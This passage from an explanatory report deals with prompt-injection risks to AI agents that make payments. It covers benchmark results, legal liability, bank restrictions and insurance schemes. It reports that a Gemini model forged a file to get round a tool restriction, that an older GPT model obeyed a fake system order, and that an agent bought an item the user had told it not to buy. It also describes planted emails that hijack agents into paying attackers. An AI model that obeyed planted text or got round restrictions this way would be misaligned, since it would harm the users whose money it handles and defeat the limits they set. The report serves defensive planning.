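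AgentDojo's original attacks now rarely work on leading models. Ma and colleagues found that its standard attack succeeded less than 10% of the time against DeepSeek-V4-Pro with no defence. GPT-5.5 resisted every fixed attack in the tests by Peters-Gill and colleagues described earlier. But *Why LLM Agents Collapse Without Oversight* reports that 50.7% of attempts on GPT-5.5 succeeded when the attack kept AgentDojo's goals but targeted the model's planning stage. This attack may need a different kind of access from the fixed ones, so the gap doesn't measure how safe GPT-5.5 is in use. Debenedetti and colleagues had expected a fixed set of attacks to be of limited use, and designed AgentDojo so that others could add new ones.

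Benchmark scores can be misleading too. *NOMOS* (2026) tested software that turns written policies into rules for tool calls. On AgentDojo's chat tasks with a Llama model, the benchmark reported a 10.5% attack success rate although no malicious action that changed anything had run. It reported 0% on the banking tasks, although planted text had diverted payments to people the user already paid. In the office tasks, it missed nine deletions ordered by the attacker. Utility scores can also be wrong. In one case described in *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), the planted text replaced the bill that the agent was supposed to pay, so even a perfectly robust agent would have failed the task.

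Chu reviewed research up to April 2026 and found no benchmark for attacks that build up over several sessions, a gap that matters more for a long deployment. In *Trustworthy Agentic AI*, Syed, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) add that studies differ so much in their tasks and assumptions about attackers that their results are hard to compare directly. The firm can use benchmarks to choose a model or a defence, but it has to measure the worst case in its own copy of the system.

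### When to repeat the test

| Change | Why the old result may no longer hold | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| New tool | It may add a way to send data out or reach another account | Everything |
| New or wider scope | An old tool can now do more | Permitted and forbidden calls, then totals |
| New model | It may find a way round that earlier models missed | The attempt by a capable agent, and the month of ordinary tasks |
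| New provider default | A cap, timeout or reset may have changed | Totals, revoked credentials and the outage test |

A new model can change how often attacks succeed and what an agent does when it meets a limit, though it doesn't affect the script, which uses no model. In the hotel tests, an older GPT model obeyed a fake system order in all 18 trials where the order could succeed, while three newer ones refused it in all 15. When the tool no longer accepted a hotel's name, Gemini forged the file to get round the restriction in 11 of 13 trials, and Claude never did.

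Providers can change defaults on their own, so the firm should also run the script on a schedule, perhaps every three months. Parts of it can run far more often. Baig and colleagues, for example, compare their list of permitted database tables with the live database every time their tests run. This check found three settings that had been wrong since someone entered them by hand.

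## Who pays for the loss that remains

Suppose a planted email makes the small firm's assistant buy three $60 gift cards from a shop the attacker runs. Each purchase is within the card's limits, so the issuer approves all three, and the firm finds $180 gone when it reads the statement. The cap has kept the loss small, but someone still has to bear it, whether the firm, the card issuer, the shop or the company that supplied the agent.

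### Legal limits on a customer's loss

In the United States, Regulation Z limits what a cardholder can owe for unauthorised use of a credit card. Regulation E does the same for debit cards and personal bank accounts. The EU's second Payment Services Directive and Britain's Payment Services Regulations 2017 set similar limits.

| | Most the customer owes for unauthorised payments | Time to report | Time to resolve |
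|---|---|---|---|
| US credit card | $50 | 60 days from the statement, to keep full dispute rights | Two billing cycles, and at most 90 days |
| US debit card or personal account | $50 if the customer reports a lost or stolen card or login within two business days of learning of it, otherwise $500 | 60 days from the statement, after which further losses have no ceiling | 10 business days, or up to 45 (90 for debit card purchases) if the bank provisionally credits the money |
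| EU account | €50, unless the customer was fraudulent or grossly negligent | Promptly, and within 13 months | End of the next business day, unless the bank suspects the customer of fraud |
| UK account | £35, with the same exceptions | Promptly, and within 13 months | End of the next business day, with the same exception |

An American business gets less protection than a consumer. Regulation E doesn't cover business accounts, so if the assistant pays from the firm's bank account, the firm depends mostly on its contract with the bank. The $50 limit covers business credit cards, but a company with ten or more employee cards from one issuer can agree to different terms. The timetable for credit card disputes applies only to consumers. Britain treats its smallest firms like consumers, but larger ones can agree to give up much of the protection.

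All these limits apply only to unauthorised payments. The firm owes at most $50 for the three gift cards if they count as unauthorised, and $180 if they don't.

### When the customer gave the agent access

Under Regulation Z, a payment is unauthorised if the person who made it had no actual, implied or apparent authority and the cardholder got no benefit from it. Regulation E also requires that the customer got no benefit, but the person need only have lacked actual authority. If the customer gave that person the card or login, their payments don't count as unauthorised until the customer tells the bank to stop accepting them. A bank can argue that a customer who connects an agent has given it the card or login. Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?* compares connecting an agent to handing someone a credit card. If that person buys the wrong thing, the bank still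 regards the purchase as authorised.

The comparison works better for mistakes than for hijackings. In a hijacking, the customer gave the card to the agent, but an attacker with no authority from anyone chose the payment. The official commentary on Regulation E treats a transfer as unauthorised if a thief got the card or login from the customer by fraud. But a hijacker may never obtain the card, because the agent makes the payment. The rules also refer to a "person" who makes the payment, and it is unclear whether that means the attacker or the customer whose software carried it out.

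A customer's claim should be strongest when an agent leaks a login and a thief uses it directly, but some banks have tried to limit their responsibility even then. *Banks warn customers* (Mark, 2026), a short summary of a TechCrunch story, reports that Citi's new terms say it may treat such transfers as authorised. Federal law voids agreements that waive a consumer's rights under Regulation E, but Mark reports that nobody has settled whether these terms conflict with that law. California is examining whether major banks are shifting these losses unfairly, according to PYMNTS's *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (2026). Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* reports that lawyers expect the matter to reach the courts.

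In the EU and Britain, a payment is authorised only if the payer consented to it in the way agreed with the bank. The bank has to prove that consent, and a record showing that someone used the card or login isn't necessarily enough. This helps a customer whose agent was hijacked. But a grossly negligent customer can owe the full amount, and a bank might argue that giving an agent the login was grossly negligent, especially if the bank's terms forbade it.

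Britain also makes banks refund many people who were tricked into sending a bank transfer themselves, up to £85,000 a claim. The scheme is based on a criminal deceiving the customer, so it may or may not cover a customer whose software was deceived. It doesn't cover card payments.

A customer may be able to recover the money without settling who authorised the charge. If the attacker's shop never delivers the gift cards, the firm can ask its issuer to dispute the charge for non-delivery. That claim is much weaker if the shop delivers the cards by email and the attacker uses them.

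### Warnings, blocks and new terms

In September 2026 a group of large banks, including Bank of America and Capital One, published principles for purchases by agents (Pizzolato, 2026, *Are banks falling behind on agentic commerce standards?*). Six banks issued the warning that came with the principles (Ofonagoro, 2026, *Six Banks Warn AI Shopping Agents Could Create New Fraud Risks*). They feared that shopping agents could expose card details, weaken payment security and spread faster than consumer protections (Revell, 2026, *Banks warn AI shopping agents could increase risk of scams*).

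JPMorgan Chase went further. In October its chief executive, Jamie Dimon, said the bank was blocking outside agents from logging in to customers' accounts or acting on them because they were "just too risky for clients and for JPMorgan" (Hong, *'You don't want rogue agents'*, 2026). *JPMorgan Stops AI Agents From Using Customer Credit Cards* (PYMNTS, 2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that in November the bank was also blocking agents from shopping with card numbers that customers had given them. Agents were already using cards from Bank of America, Capital One and Citigroup.

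Wells Fargo has also changed its terms to make customers responsible for what their AI agents do with their money, according to PYMNTS's *Wells Fargo Tells Customers They Are Responsible for AI Agents* (2026). Mark says Citi, PNC, Citizens, JPMorgan and Bank of America have made similar changes.

Banks reasonably worry about evidence. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) notes that a bank may see what an agent spent without seeing what the shopper authorised. A bank that has to refund every disputed purchase would therefore pay for mistakes by software it didn't choose and can't inspect. Albu's *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* (2026) reports that Bank of America says its restrictions will last while it works out who is liable for payments that AI authorises, and that a person should approve money leaving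 an account.

The banks also have a commercial reason to keep agents out. According to Albu, American lenders have told regulators that agents could move customers' idle deposits into products that pay more interest. That would cost the banks money, but many customers would welcome it. Customers who are free to hire a human bookkeeper can fairly ask why the bank should choose their software. Blocks are also hard to enforce completely, and CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts* reports that banks had already detected agents working in customers' accounts.

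Banks can restrict AI assistants without banning them. Hong describes how Scalable Capital, a German bank, let customers connect ChatGPT, Claude or Grok to its investment platform. Customers had to approve each trade, and the assistants couldn't make payments or withdraw money.

JPMorgan's block on card numbers is easier to defend than a ban on all agents, because customers have safer ways to pay. Stripe, for example, lets agents pay with a one-time virtual card, although merchants complain that it counts as a commercial card and costs them more to accept. In a PYMNTS survey, 52% of consumers wanted to choose how they paid when an agent prepared a $300 purchase. An issuer could respect that preference without accepting every agent.

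### Signed records as evidence

*Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (Luitel, 2026) describes a case in which a user tells an agent to find a shirt for under $30 but not to buy it, and the agent buys one anyway. The shop has a record of an order from the user's account, the agent provider has a record of the instruction not to buy, and the payment service has a record of the charge. All three records can be accurate, yet none links the charge to the task the user set. The agent may have used a valid access token that the user approved weeks earlier, and the shop could not see the new restriction.

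AP2's signed mandates, which set conditions on what an agent may buy, fill part of this gap. Luitel says they can show the limits the user approved and the information each participant received. If the mandate allowed only printer paper, the firm could use it to show that the gift cards were outside the assistant's instructions. AP2 doesn't determine who bears the loss, how long each company must keep the records, or how a customer can retrieve them.

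Signed records can also count against the customer. If the firm had signed a mandate for "office supplies, up to $60" and the shop listed gift cards as office supplies, the records would show a purchase that met every condition. They would be good evidence that the firm had authorised such purchases, and would not show that a stranger's email had prompted this one. Evidence of the hijacking is more likely to be in the mailbox and the agent's logs, so the firm should save a copy of the planted email where the assistant can't read it before deleting the original.

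Luitel proposes giving each task its own reference, which the shop, the payment service and the agent provider would all record. The provider would sign a statement linking that reference to the user, the agent and the user's limits, and the shop would check the statement before accepting payment. This would have stopped the shirt purchase. A hijacked purchase within the task's limits would still go through, though investigators could trace it more easily.

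Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act (S. 5051), introduced on 21 July 2026, would go some way towards this. It would generally require agents that act for users under limited, revocable authority to keep real-time records of their actions. It would also direct the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to identify or develop ways to verify that a user had delegated authority. Luitel points out that it would not expressly require records to be linked across the agent provider, the shop and the payment service. It was still a bill when Luitel wrote about it in late August, so a buyer shouldn't rely on it in a dispute. NIST's draft plan from February starts with agents inside organisations and leaves consumer agents that deal with outside companies for later.

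### Guarantees and insurance

The company that supplies an agent usually promises little compensation for losses. OpenAI's and Anthropic's 2025 business terms capped their liability at twelve months of fees, with exceptions, according to *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues, 2026). Under such a cap, a firm paying $30 a month could claim at most $360. The customer may also need the provider's own logs to prove a claim against it.

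Hua and colleagues propose that providers put up money in advance:

1. The provider registers a promise in a program on a blockchain, such as that the agent will pay only shops on an approved list and never more than $60 at a time. It deposits a reserve and sets a fixed payout for a breach.
2. Software around the agent records each tool call and permission. After each record, it sends the user a signed fingerprint of everything so far, so that later changes are detectable.
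3. A user who finds a breach files a claim and pays a deposit, which goes to the provider if the claim fails.
4. The provider has three days to send the full record to an independent verifier, which compares it with the fingerprints and applies the rule.
5. The user gets the payout if the agent broke the promise, or if the provider doesn't produce a matching record in time.

The user doesn't have to prove negligence or put a value on the loss, but software has to be able to check whether the promise was kept. The firm would have a claim for the gift cards if the promise covered the approved list and the attacker's shop wasn't on it, but not if the promise covered only the amount of each payment.

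Across three benchmarks, the system detected at least one breach in 63.6% of the runs that contained breaches. That rose to 79.8% after Hua and colleagues changed the agents to record permissions and other details in a structured form. The false-positive rate was about 7% in both cases. These results assume that the recording software works correctly and that the agent can't tamper with it.

Users could also hijack their own agents to collect the money. Hua and colleagues accept this because they think an agent should keep its promises no matter who plants the text. Still, a provider would be unwise to set a payout far above a user's likely loss. Widespread attacks are harder to cover. In their example, a reserve of 1 ether (a cryptocurrency) backs payouts of 0.1 ether each. If one planted email hijacked a thousand agents, the reserve would cover ten claims, and the other 990 would have to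 wait for more money.

In April 2026, researchers from Microsoft, Google DeepMind, Columbia University and two other companies published the Agentic Risk Standard, which draws more on ordinary finance. Lichtenberg (2026) describes how it works in *What do you do when your AI agent hallucinates with your money?* A customer's fee for a job such as writing a report stays in escrow until someone verifies the work. If the agent needs the customer's own money, for example to exchange currency, the provider also has to post collateral. For a premium, an underwriter can then agree to reimburse the customer if the agent fails. The standard sets out how customers file claims and what triggers a refund. Its developers say the main difficulty will be pricing the risk.

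A fixed cap makes pricing much easier. Suppose an insurer covers one hijacking a year for a firm whose agent spends from a $300 prepaid balance. The premium that would just cover the expected claims is

premium = chance of at least one successful attack in the year × $300

If an agent receives 200 planted emails a year and each has an independent 0.1% chance of succeeding, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 18%, and the premium is $54. If the insurer has misjudged the agent and each email's chance is really 2%, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 98%, and the premium should have been $295. The insurer has lost money, but with the cap the right premium could never have been more than $300. Without a cap, there would be no limit to what the same mistake could cost the insurer.

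An insurer with 10,000 such customers would still need $3 million available in case one email hijacked all their agents. And a firm that can afford to lose $300 hardly needs insurance against it. Cover makes more sense for an agent that has to spend thousands of dollars a day to do its job.

### Losses that money doesn't repair

A refund restores the $180, but no payment can undo the leak of 300 customers' names and addresses. Insurance might cover the cost of warning those customers, though they would still face the risk of fraud. Fixed payouts fit this kind of harm badly. Under the scheme by Hua and colleagues, each promise pays at most once per session, so leaking 300 emails in a session triggers the same payout as leaking one. Money also can't recreate a deleted file that had no backup, or withdraw a false message that a customer has already acted on. For these harms, the firm has to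 rely on limiting what the agent can reach.

### Before giving an agent a card

A buyer should get written answers to these questions from the card issuer and the agent's supplier:

1. **Who refunds a payment the agent made while hijacked?** Some issuers cover stolen card numbers but not purchases by an agent the customer connected. American Express pledged in April to cover purchases when agents go wrong, as reported by Kubinec (2026), in *American Express releases tools to build AI payments*. In November Kiplinger called it the only credit card provider offering such protection. The buyer should check which agents, cards and kinds of error it covers.
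2. **How soon must the customer report it, and when does the money come back?** A firm that reads its statements every three months could miss a 60-day deadline.
3. **What evidence does the issuer accept?** The firm may need the original instruction, the agent's logs, the shop's receipt and any signed mandate. It should confirm how long the supplier keeps the logs and whether customers can download them.
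4. **How does the customer withdraw the agent's access?** Mark reports that banks have told customers to keep written proof when they do this. Under Regulation E, the notice can also determine whether later payments count as unauthorised.

If the issuer won't promise in writing to refund the firm, the firm should assume it will bear the cost of every payment the agent makes and set the cap at an amount it can afford to lose.
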